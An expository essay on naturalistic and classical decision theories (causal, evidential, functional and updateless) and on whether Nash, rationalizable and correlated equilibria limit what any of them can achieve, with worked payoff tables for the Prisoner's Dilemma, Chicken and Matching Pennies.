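# Naturalistic and non-naturalistic decision theories, and whether game-theoretic equilibria constrain them

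## Decision theories, games and the question between them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Game theory is the study of situations in which each agent's outcome also depends on the others' choices. In both fields, an agent can be a person, a firm, an animal, a program or anything else with options and a ranking of possible outcomes. The two fields share most of their mathematics, but theorists disagree about which is more fundamental. Some treat a game as a decision problem in which the environment contains other agents, so a good enough decision theory would cover games too. Others think games have their own principles, which constrain agents however they decide.

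The disagreement matters most for theories about agents that are part of the world they act on and may share it with copies of themselves. A naturalistic decision theory treats the agent, and every other player, as an ordinary part of the world, whereas a classical one treats the agent's choice as a free input from outside it. Do the two kinds of theory reach different conclusions when several agents interact? Does equilibrium, the central concept of game theory, constrain both?

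### Two games

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical form in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. The simplest way to write down a game is a payoff matrix, a table with one player's options as rows, the other's as columns, and both payoffs in each cell, the row player's first. A payoff is a number for how much a player values the outcome, and it reflects everything the player cares about, including any concern for the other player's welfare.

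In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player can cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's move before choosing.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Column cooperates with probability q. Row then expects 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, and the same is true for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) reports a broad belief that rational agents who play the game once must both defect, and then studies programs that do better.

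Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Here the better move depends on what the other driver does. Going straight earns 7 rather than 6 if the other driver swerves, but 0 rather than 2 if the other driver goes straight.

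Game theorists analyse both games with the same vocabulary. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's options. A *best response* is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, the strategies s₁*, …, sₙ* form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

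uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*),

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ* stands for what everybody except i does. The same s₋ᵢ* appears on both sides. The definition thus compares what player i gets with what i would get by switching while everyone else carries on as before. Such a switch is a unilateral deviation, and a good part of the dispute turns on what carrying on as before amounts to.

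The Prisoner's Dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, both drivers randomize. If Column swerves with probability q, Row expects 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q from swerving and 7q from going straight, and these are equal at q = 2/3. Each driver then swerves two times in three and expects about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't favor any of the three. It also doesn't specify how players reach an equilibrium or whether they deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that game theorists don't imply deliberation when they call an action "chosen", since natural selection or a market can produce the disposition to act that way.

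### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The classical picture of a single decision comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) separates acts, states and outcomes. States describe everything outside the agent's control. Outcomes, which Savage called consequences, are what the agent ends up with. An act is a function from states to outcomes: it fixes what the agent gets in each state. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, there are a unique probability measure P over states and a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent likes act f at least as much as act g exactly when

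Σ P(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)·u(g(s)),

with both sums running over the states s. The agent behaves, in other words, as if it were maximising expected utility.

The Prisoner's Dilemma fits this form easily. There are two states, *Column cooperates* and *Column defects*. For Row, cooperating is the function that yields 2 in the first state and 0 in the second, and defecting is the function that yields 3 and 1. Defecting does better in each state, so it has the higher expected payoff under every probability measure. But before any calculation, the modeller has already taken the important step of treating Column's move as a state, something on which Row's choice has no bearing.

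Naturalists object that Savage's framework is neither rich enough nor austere enough. *Richness* requires the model to contain every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about itself. Savage's acts are not events, so "I will defect" has no probability. *Austerity* requires the model to contain only what the agent thinks possible, but Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes. With two states and the four payoffs 0, 1, 2 and 3, there are sixteen such functions, and only two of them are options in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row must therefore rank an act that yields 3 if Column defects and 0 if Column cooperates, even if Row is certain that nobody could perform it.

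Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker built the main alternative in the 1960s. Their framework puts acts, states and outcomes into a single algebra of propositions, with one probability measure and one desirability measure. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. "I defect" is then a proposition like "it rains", and the agent can leave out whatever it considers impossible. The framework meets both conditions, though arguably it still lacks an account of how an agent comes to regard some propositions as under its control.

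That missing piece is the hard part. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) introduces it with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the entire game in his mind, and never has to think about himself. For him the world is a function from button presses to pixels, and he considers another action by evaluating that function at another input. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is also separate from its environment. It weighs every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot be inside any of them. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

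Emmy, by contrast, is part of the environment she acts on. She has no well-defined input or output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same material as everything else. Because the environment is so much larger than she is, it may contain other copies of her. She will take only one action, and that action is itself a fact about the environment, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the others.

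Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that knows its own program may already be certain that it will take the ten. It then assigns zero probability to taking the five, so calculating the expected utility of the five by conditional probability means dividing by zero.

An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose it takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and takes the ten otherwise. If there is a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", the agent finds it and takes the five. The first half of the sentence is then true, and so is the second, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove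 "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So the proof exists, and the agent takes the five if it has enough time to search.

The definition of Nash equilibrium depends on this kind of comparison, between what a player gets and what the player would have got by acting otherwise. The comparison needs no additional rule in Alexei's case, but Emmy's requires a rule for evaluating the acts she does not take, and putting her inside the model does not provide one.

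### Four decision theories and a twin

The main decision theories are rival rules of this kind. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. In Judea Pearl's notation, it picks the act a that maximises Σ P(o | do(a))·u(o), where o ranges over outcomes and do(a) means setting the act by an intervention, which can change the act's effects but not its causes. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent maximises expected utility conditional on taking the act, Σ P(o | a)·u(o), which takes into account outcomes the act is evidence for, even if it does not cause them.

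*Functional decision theory* (FDT) applies the intervention to the procedure that produces the act instead of to the act itself. The agent chooses the best output given that the procedure produces the same output wherever it runs, so it maximises Σ P(o | do(FDT(x) = a))·u(o), where x is the decision problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent selects a decision rule instead of a single action and traces logical instead of physical causation.

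*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which describes the agent as an algorithm that has access to its own source code and a string of all its memories and sensory data, and must choose which string to output. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before any observation. Demski's post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) distinguishes two main versions. In UDT 1.0, after observing x, the agent takes the action a that maximises the expected utility of "my code outputs a on seeing x" under its original prior. In UDT 1.1, it first finds the best complete policy π, a map from every possible observation to an action, and then takes the action π(x).

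The second version, UDT 1.1, lets the agent hunt stag with itself, as Demski puts it. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting the stag together, a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, and either can settle for a hare. Suppose both hunters are copies of one agent, and one sees the east side of the wood while the other sees the west. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects its code to output "hare" on seeing the west will also output "hare" on seeing the east. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and chooses "stag in both places" because it is the best one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several other variants.

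The four theories are easiest to tell apart in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players run the same decision procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) introduces the case with a "perfect psychological twin" as the opponent. The calculations below use the payoffs above and assume the agent is sure its opponent is such a twin.

| Theory | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting | Choice |
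|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2q | 1 + 2q | Defect |
| EDT | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| FDT | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| UDT | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

The CDT agent reasons that its act cannot affect the twin's, so q, the probability that the twin cooperates, is the same whether it cooperates or defects. Even if it knows that the twin will make the same choice, it leaves that knowledge out of the calculation, so it defects, and two CDT twins get 1 each. The EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that the twin cooperates. The FDT agent intervenes on the procedure both players run, so both moves change together. The UDT agent asks how good it would be for its code, which both players run, to output "cooperate".

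FDT agents do not always cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that an FDT agent defects against a CDT player, since the CDT player's move does not depend on the shared procedure. The paper also considers players whose decisions match 80% of the time. If this rate is the same whichever move the agent makes, the FDT agent expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Below a match rate of 75%, it defects.

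EDT and FDT agree about the twin for different reasons, and they disagree in other cases. Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of having the gene, so an EDT agent, on the simplest reading of the case, abstains. CDT and FDT agents who enjoy smoking will smoke, because neither the act nor the decision procedure affects whether they have the gene. However, FDT needs an account of what would follow logically if a procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, listed such "logical counterfactuals" among the promising topics for future research. In 2023, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* still described a formal theory of logical causality as something FDT would need.

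How an agent evaluates acts is separate from whether the model contains the agent. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework accommodates CDT as well as EDT. Conversely, a contributor to *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT*, an online discussion, suspects that a UDT agent's policy still satisfies Savage's axioms if the labels "act" and "state" are applied correctly. That is a conjecture, but it is a reason to be wary of equating "naturalistic" with "cooperates with its twin".

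### Are other players special?

The word has a second ambiguity, which concerns the other players. *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (Spohn 1982) describes the usual account, on which decision theory deals with single persons in isolation and game theory deals with several persons whose decisions depend on one another. Decision theory is then the one-person case of game theory.

There are reasons to think that a decision theory needs something extra to deal with other people. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry gives the example of a river with three bridges: a safe one, one where falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross, and one where cobras kill 20%. Rocks and cobras do not anticipate anyone's choice, so one takes the safe bridge. Suppose, however, that the person crossing is a fugitive, and that an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at only one bridge and shoots anyone who comes over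 it. She can reproduce any argument the fugitive has for choosing a particular bridge. The fugitive could simply measure how often rocks fall, but how often the pursuer waits at each bridge depends on what she expects the fugitive to do. If both want only to win, then in equilibrium the fugitive chooses at random, takes the cobra bridge most often (about 37% of the time), and survives about 60% of the time.

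Demski wants game theory to be an application of decision theory, not an extension of it. He explained this in 2019 in the comments under *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, after one participant claimed that multiplayer games have no best player and another added that, where several Nash equilibria exist, the best strategy depends on which one the opponent is aiming for. Demski replied that he was after something else, an approach he called "naturalistic" for want of a better term, in which "there should be no special reasoning which applies only to other agents". He wrote that standard game theory lacks this to varying degrees. Earlier in the thread, he had objected that Nash equilibrium presupposes players who somehow know which equilibrium they are in.

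The commenter who replied denied that there was anything to remove. Game theory needs no special reasoning about agents, the commenter wrote, because "It doesn't care how players reason". Players might not reason at all, as with the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three forms with mating strategies that beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. Players who do reason still cannot reason their way out of a situation unilaterally, whether their decision theory is naturalistic or not. The commenter therefore regards game theory as "an upper bound on all possible decision theories", not as an application of some future one.

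Neither comment comes with a proof, and the two are partly about different things. Demski's complaint is about how a player should think, while the reply is about what any player can achieve, however it thinks. One could accept both, since the right decision theory may need no separate treatment of other agents even if no decision theory lets a player achieve more than equilibrium allows.

Demski's sense of "naturalistic" also differs from the one in *Embedded Agency*, and an agent can satisfy either without the other. AIXI passes the test in the comment because it treats other players as part of the environment it predicts, but it is the standard example of an agent outside its world. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes a program that is the reverse case. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else, even a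 copy with one extra comment in the code. Like its opponent, which can read its code, the program is part of the world, but its rule concerns only opponents.

Whether the two kinds of theory reach different conclusions is likewise separate from whether a common bound holds. Two FDT twins cooperate and two CDT twins defect, so FDT and CDT disagree about at least this game. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the matrix, so it also seems to breach the bound. But the word used in the reply was "unilaterally", and an agent whose twin always does the same cannot change one move alone. A defender of the bound can answer that the twins are really playing a different game, and an opponent can answer that a bound is weak if it stops applying whenever the players resemble each other. In Chicken, one equilibrium gives Row 7 and another gives Row 2, so two decision theories could both stay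 within the bound and still leave Row with very different payoffs.

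## The case that equilibrium limits every decision theory

The argument for a universal bound starts from the fact that one can check whether a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium from the payoff table alone, without knowing how the players chose them. Suppose a new decision theory leads its followers to strategies that are not in equilibrium. By definition, at least one follower could have earned more by switching strategies while the others kept theirs, so a player who reasoned more crudely could have done better in that position, however sophisticated the theory is.

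### Equilibrium without reasoning

The clearest cases of equilibrium among players that do not deliberate come from evolutionary biology. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to conflicts between animals, treating inherited ways of behaving as strategies and numbers of offspring as payoffs. *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* explains that the players in such games need not be rational. They only need strategies that they pass on to their offspring, and the object of study becomes the strategy rather than the player.

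Maynard Smith's central concept is the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a strategy that no rare mutant can displace once nearly every member of a population uses it. Write u(s, t) for the payoff to an animal that plays s against one that plays t. Strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, either

u(s, s) > u(t, s), or u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t).

A rare mutant mostly meets ordinary members of the population, so the comparison between u(s, s) and u(t, s) matters most. If those two are equal, the occasional meetings with mutants decide which strategy does better. Whether u(s, s) is greater than u(t, s) or equal to it, s is a best response to itself, so two animals that play s are in a Nash equilibrium.

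Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs and play Chicken, with the payoffs 6, 2, 7 and 0 as extra offspring. As with the two drivers, swerving and going straight have the same average payoff when others swerve two-thirds of the time. If more than two-thirds of the animals swerve, those that go straight leave more offspring, so the share of swervers falls. If fewer do, swervers leave more offspring and their share rises. The population therefore settles at the drivers' mixed equilibrium. A strategy of swerving with probability 2/3 also passes the stability test. Against a mutant that swerves with some other probability q, its average payoff is 3(2/3 − q)² higher than the mutant's against another mutant.

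No animal in this story calculates anything, yet the population ends up with an average payoff of 4.67. If all of them swerved, they would average 6, but an animal that went straight would then earn 7 and its descendants would spread. This is the most persuasive case for the bound, because a bad decision theory cannot explain the lost payoff.

The side-blotched lizard, a less tidy example, has three forms of male, which Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described in *Nature* in 1996. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow-throated males hold no territory, look like females and mate by stealth. Orange males displace blue ones, yellow males slip into the large territories that orange males cannot watch, and blue males keep yellow ones out. Over six breeding seasons in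 California, the most successful form changed from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue.

The lizards play a game without reasoning, but they are a poor example of a population at rest in equilibrium, since the proportions of each type keep changing. Even in ordinary rock, paper, scissors, where wins and losses are the same size, the only Nash equilibrium fails Maynard Smith's test. A player who chooses each option a third of the time averages 0 against any mutant, and the mutant also averages 0 against its own kind, so selection does not remove the mutant.

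The evolutionary argument also relies on random pairing. If cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma met only cooperators and defectors met only defectors, cooperators would average 2 and defectors 1, and cooperation would spread. So natural selection enforces the bound when an animal's strategy gives no information about its opponent's, which isn't true of twins who run the same procedure.

The claim that game theory sets "an upper bound on all possible decision theories" is also ambiguous. It could refer to what a player can guarantee, to what a publicly known theory can recommend, or to the idea that some way of playing is best, and each of these readings requires different assumptions.

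### What a player can guarantee

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If Row shows heads with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 2p − 1 when Column shows heads and 1 − 2p when Column shows tails. These add up to 0, so they cannot both be positive. No method therefore guarantees Row an expected payoff above 0, and tossing a fair coin guarantees exactly 0.

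Here 0 is Row's *minimax value*, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold Row, however well Row responds. Column can hold Row to 0 by tossing a fair coin, because Row's expected payoff is then 0 whatever Row does. More generally, if the other players are free to play strategies that hold a player to v, no method of choosing can guarantee that player more than v. This is true whichever decision theory the player follows, and even if the player follows none. It does not imply that a player can secure v, since an opponent who could also predict how Row's coin will land would win every round.

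A player who predicts others well can still earn more than the minimax value for as long as they stay predictable. Suppose that Column, who needs the coins to differ, carelessly shows heads 60% of the time. If Row always shows heads, Row wins 1 in 60% of rounds and loses 1 in the other 40%, an expected gain of 0.2 a round, or 200 over a thousand rounds. Flipping a fair coin would earn Row nothing on average against the same opponent. Always showing heads is riskier, though, since Column could notice the pattern and take 1 from Row in every round.

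In games where one player's gain is not the other's loss, the bound is looser still. In Chicken, Column can hold Row to 2 by going straight, and Row can secure 2 by swerving, but the three Nash equilibria give Row 2, 4.67 and 7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax value is 1, and twins who cooperate get 2 each. The version of the bound with the most secure proof does not rule this out, because the proof concerns opponents who are free to defect whatever the player does.

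### Theories that everybody knows

A stronger version concerns what a decision theory can recommend once everyone knows it. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern argue indirectly, by assuming that a complete and convincing theory of two-person zero-sum games exists and working out what it must be like. A player who knows the theory must assume that the opponent has used it to find out the player's strategy. A satisfactory theory must therefore recommend strategies that do not leave a player worse off if the opponent discovers them.

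An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Game Theory* shows how this can work. The numbers are Row's winnings, which Column pays.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **R2** | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| **R3** | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The worst results of Row's three options are 1, 5 and 3, so R2 secures at least 5. The most Column could lose under each of its options is 7, 5 and 10, so C2 limits the loss to 5. Either player could announce this choice in advance without doing worse.

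R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa extended the argument to games with other payoffs in *Games and Decisions* (1957). If a theory picks out one strategy for each player, and knowing the theory is not to make anyone choose differently, then the strategies must form an equilibrium. Suppose a theory told both drivers in Chicken to swerve. Row, who knows the theory, would infer that Column is going to swerve and would go straight for 7 instead of 6. Column would reason in the same way, and they would crash. The theory would have defeated itself. The argument has five premises:

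1. For each game, the theory recommends exactly one strategy, pure or mixed, to each player.
2. Every player knows the theory and the payoffs, and can work out what the theory recommends to everybody.
3. Every player expects the others to follow the theory.
4. A player who considers departing from the recommendation treats the others' strategies as settled, and departs if that pays more.
5. A theory is unsatisfactory if people who know it have reason to depart from it.

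These premises imply that each player knows what the others will do and departs from the theory unless its recommendation is a best response. So a satisfactory theory gives each player a recommendation that is a best response to what the others do, which makes its recommendations a Nash equilibrium. Unlike the limit on guarantees, this conclusion applies to every kind of game, but all five premises are open to question.

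A theory need not recommend exactly one strategy. If it permitted both moves in Chicken, its followers could not predict one another, and the argument would not apply. If the theory must pick one strategy and treat drivers in identical positions alike, the only equilibrium it can recommend is the mixed one, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 4.67.

The argument assumes that players can work out the recommendations, which is hard for agents of limited size. A commenter under *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* imagines a game whose payoffs are two digits of the 200th busy beaver number, an astronomically large number from the theory of computation. Nash equilibrium analysis assumes that the players know these digits. The commenter suspects that Nash equilibrium is of little use for embedded agents in general, because they would need full-size models of themselves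 and other agents.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, points out that in a two-person game the first player has reason to play an equilibrium strategy only if she believes that the second will do so. Whether the second does so depends in turn on what he believes about the first, and so on. Aumann writes that to many people this will sound like a circular argument, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

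The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Mathias Risse's example of a self-enforcing agreement, which challenges the same point. Two players have agreed to play R2 and C2 in the following game, but nobody can enforce the agreement.

| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **R2** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each could get 4 by breaking the agreement alone, so it is not a Nash equilibrium. But if both break it they get nothing, whereas a player who keeps it gets at least 2. Risse thinks this may be enough to make both keep it. However, if Row thinks Column will keep it with probability q, keeping it is worth 2 + q to Row and breaking it is worth 4q, so keeping it is better only when q is below 2/3. The agreement can therefore hold among cautious players, but not among players who are confident that it will hold. Luce and Raiffa's argument is about players who do expect the agreement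 to be kept, so the example does not refute it.

Defenders of cooperation between twins reject the premise that a player treats the others' strategies as settled, because if one twin departs from the recommendation, the other does too. What to hold fixed when a player deviates is a separate dispute, but the argument does not lead to Nash equilibrium without this premise.

The standard for a satisfactory theory is also weaker than it looks. If Row expects Column to swerve two times in three, Row's expected payoff is 4.67 whether Row swerves, goes straight or mixes the two in any proportion. Row therefore has no reason to depart from the mixed equilibrium, but no reason to follow it either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty for agreements to play mixed strategies and traces it to Luce and Raiffa themselves. Once a coin toss has picked a player's move, it is unclear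 what reason the player has to make it.

The indirect argument depends on publicity, which concerns the players' beliefs. It does not apply to lizards, secret theories or theories that only a few people follow. The careless opponent in Matching Pennies has not read the theory, and a player who knows this can profitably ignore its advice to toss a coin. The argument needs players who know a theory, expect others to follow it and respond in a particular way, so a defender of the bound cannot rely on it while also claiming that game theory does not depend on how players reason.

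### Whether there is a best player

Perhaps the bound means only that no decision theory can be called the best at games. The participant who made this claim in the discussion of *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* thinks it also applies to theories of how to choose the best player, because any such theory depends on which other players exist.

In Chicken, for example, the best response to a driver who always goes straight is to swerve, for a payoff of 2, while the best response to a driver who always swerves is to go straight, for a payoff of 7. A player who cannot tell these opponents apart will get less than the best available payoff against at least one of them.

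Being able to recognise opponents doesn't solve the problem. Another participant observes that for any strategy in modal combat, a contest between programs that can prove things about one another, there is a second strategy that tries to defect against exactly that one. Suppose a program X plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. X gets at most 1. A program that always defects would get 3, and if X is that program, any other program would get at least 2. So whatever program X is, it is not the best player in a world that contains this opponent.

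The argument works, but it does not depend on equilibrium. It would work equally well for a single agent with no other players if the environment penalised whatever program the agent runs. In the same discussion, Demski replies similarly that even with one player, no strategy is optimal in every environment, but decision theory still identifies one that is optimal given the agent's uncertainty about the environment. He finds this analysis fairly satisfying. He thinks the trouble with Nash equilibrium is that it offers no equally satisfying analysis, but he doubts that game theory must lack one. The absence of a best player therefore does not rule out a decision theory that does well against the opponents an agent is likely to meet.

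### What rationality alone requires

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) took the Bayesian view that probabilities express a person's opinions. They criticised the search for "solution concepts", such as Nash equilibrium, because it often blurs the difference between how players should behave and how they do behave. They held that a player needs an opinion about what the opponent will do and should maximise expected utility given that opinion. In a game played once, every other part of the player's opinion is irrelevant, according to a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). On this view, a player who thinks Column shows heads 60% of the time should show heads and doesn't need to find an equilibrium to decide.

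John Harsanyi replied in the same issue of *Management Science* with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He objected that Kadane and Larkey ignore important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that even when players do not expect complete rationality, normative game theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

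A game from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what this information can do.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Middle** | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 4 |

Suppose Row is sure that Column will choose Center. Row's best response is then Bottom, with a payoff of 3, and Kadane and Larkey would advise Row to choose it. But Top gives Row less than Middle in every column, so a rational Row never chooses Top. If Column knows this, Column has no reason to choose Center, because Left gives Column more against both Middle and Bottom. If Row knows that Column knows it, Row cannot expect Center and has no reason to choose Bottom, since Middle is better against both Left and Right. Column can follow this reasoning too, and chooses Left. The outcome is Middle and Left, with payoffs of 5 and 4.

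Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce turned this way of thinking into a general concept in separate papers of 1984. A strategy is *rationalizable* if it survives repeated rounds of removal. The first round removes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the other players will do. Each later round does the same, but allows only beliefs about the strategies that remain. The concept assumes that the game and the players' rationality are *common knowledge*, which means that all the players know both, all know that all know both, and so on without end.

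Every strategy in a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, but the converse is false. In Chicken, going straight is a best response if the other driver swerves with a probability above 2/3, and swerving is a best response if that probability is lower. Neither option can be ruled out, so all four outcomes are compatible with common knowledge of rationality. The drivers will crash if each is confident that the other will swerve, and if each expects the other to go straight, both will swerve and get 6, more than either expected. Every strategy in Matching Pennies is also rationalizable.

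So Harsanyi is right that mutual expectations of rationality can rule out beliefs that Kadane and Larkey would allow, but they rule out very little in Chicken and nothing in Matching Pennies. The constraint is much firmer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the only best response to any fixed belief about the other player. This argument assumes that a player's belief stays the same whichever action she considers, which may not hold for twins who reason alike.

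### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann argued that Bayesian rationality leads to equilibrium after all, though to a broader kind than Nash's. He had introduced *correlated equilibrium* in 1974. Suppose that chance picks one of the possible outcomes of a game and tells each player only his or her own part in it. The players are free to ignore these recommendations. A distribution over joint recommendations is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying, provided that the others obey. With two players, let p(a, b) be the probability that Row hears a and Column hears b. Row has no reason to disobey if, for every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

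Σ p(a, b)·[u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over Column's recommendations b and u is Row's payoff. A matching condition applies to Column.

Aumann uses Chicken with the payoffs above. Chance picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3. If Row hears "go straight", Column must have heard "swerve", so Row gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If Row hears "swerve", Column is equally likely to have heard either recommendation. On average, Row gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying. Obeying is best in both cases, and the same holds for Column. Each driver expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, compared with 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and they never crash. No lottery over the three Nash equilibria would give both drivers as much.

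Equilibrium still limits the drivers' payoffs when their moves are correlated. If a random device assigns "swerve" to both drivers too often, a driver assigned "swerve" will think the other probably was too, and will go straight. The best arrangement that both will obey puts probability 1/2 on both swerving and 1/4 on each outcome in which only one driver goes straight. Each driver's expected payoff is then 5.25, less than the 6 each would get if both always swerved.

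To show that Bayesian players end up in such an equilibrium, Aumann starts from a set of states, each of which specifies everything that any player may be uncertain about, including what every player does. Each player's information divides these states into cells, and the player knows which cell contains the true state but not which state it is. Since players know their own choices, each player takes the same action in every state of a cell. The players share a prior probability distribution over the states, and at every state each player takes an action that maximises their expected payoff given the cell that contains that state.

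The theorem is that the players' actions then have the distribution of a correlated equilibrium. In each cell where Row takes action a, a has at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative a′, since Row is rational. The same therefore holds on average across all these cells. A player told only to take a would know only that the true state was in one of these cells, and so would have no reason to disobey. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium can arise from rational players with suitable information.

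Unlike Savage's states, Aumann's include the player's own act. In this respect his players are inside the model, as a naturalistic theory demands, and he regards this as his main innovation. He considers the objection that the players seem to have no freedom, since the state already contains their choices. He replies that the model describes the point of view of an outside observer, who does not know what the players will choose. He also considers the objection that a player should not use his or her own choice as a clue to what others will do. He replies that the player conditions on the information that leads to the choice, not on the choice itself.

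That reply determines what happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Aumann's player keeps the same beliefs about the others when comparing actions, because the player's information stays the same. Defecting always gives a higher payoff on this comparison, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Aumann's version gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 6 and the victim gets 0. A coin toss that decided who defects would give both players an average of 3, but the one who had to cooperate would refuse. Aumann's players are part of the world, but they cooperate no more than Savage's would. The theorem limits agents who evaluate their options in this way, and a twin who uses evidential or functional decision theory doesn't evaluate them this way.

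### The common prior

The theorem depends heavily on the shared prior. Aumann defends it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On this view, people can disagree only because they have learned different things. Without this assumption, the theorem yields only a *subjective correlated equilibrium*, in which each player finds it optimal to obey according to their own probabilities. Aumann shows how weak this condition is with a game in which Column pays Row the following amounts.

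| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Row can secure 1 by choosing Top, and Column can limit the loss to 1 by choosing Left. With a common prior, rational players must choose these options. Suppose instead that both players avoid them. Row thinks there is a 2/3 chance that their positions will match (Middle with Center, or Bottom with Right), while Column thinks there is a 2/3 chance that they will differ. Row expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, and so does Column. Each would expect only 2 from switching to the safe option. Both are therefore maximising expected utility, even though they cannot both win 3, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

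Aumann notes that in any two-person game without weakly dominated actions (actions that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats), some subjective correlated equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff as close as one likes to that player's maximum. In Chicken, for example, each driver could expect nearly 7. In *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to a version of rationalizability in which a player may think that several opponents' choices are correlated, and that this version is equivalent to a refinement of subjective correlated equilibrium. Equilibrium without a common prior therefore requires no more of the players than common knowledge of rationality does.

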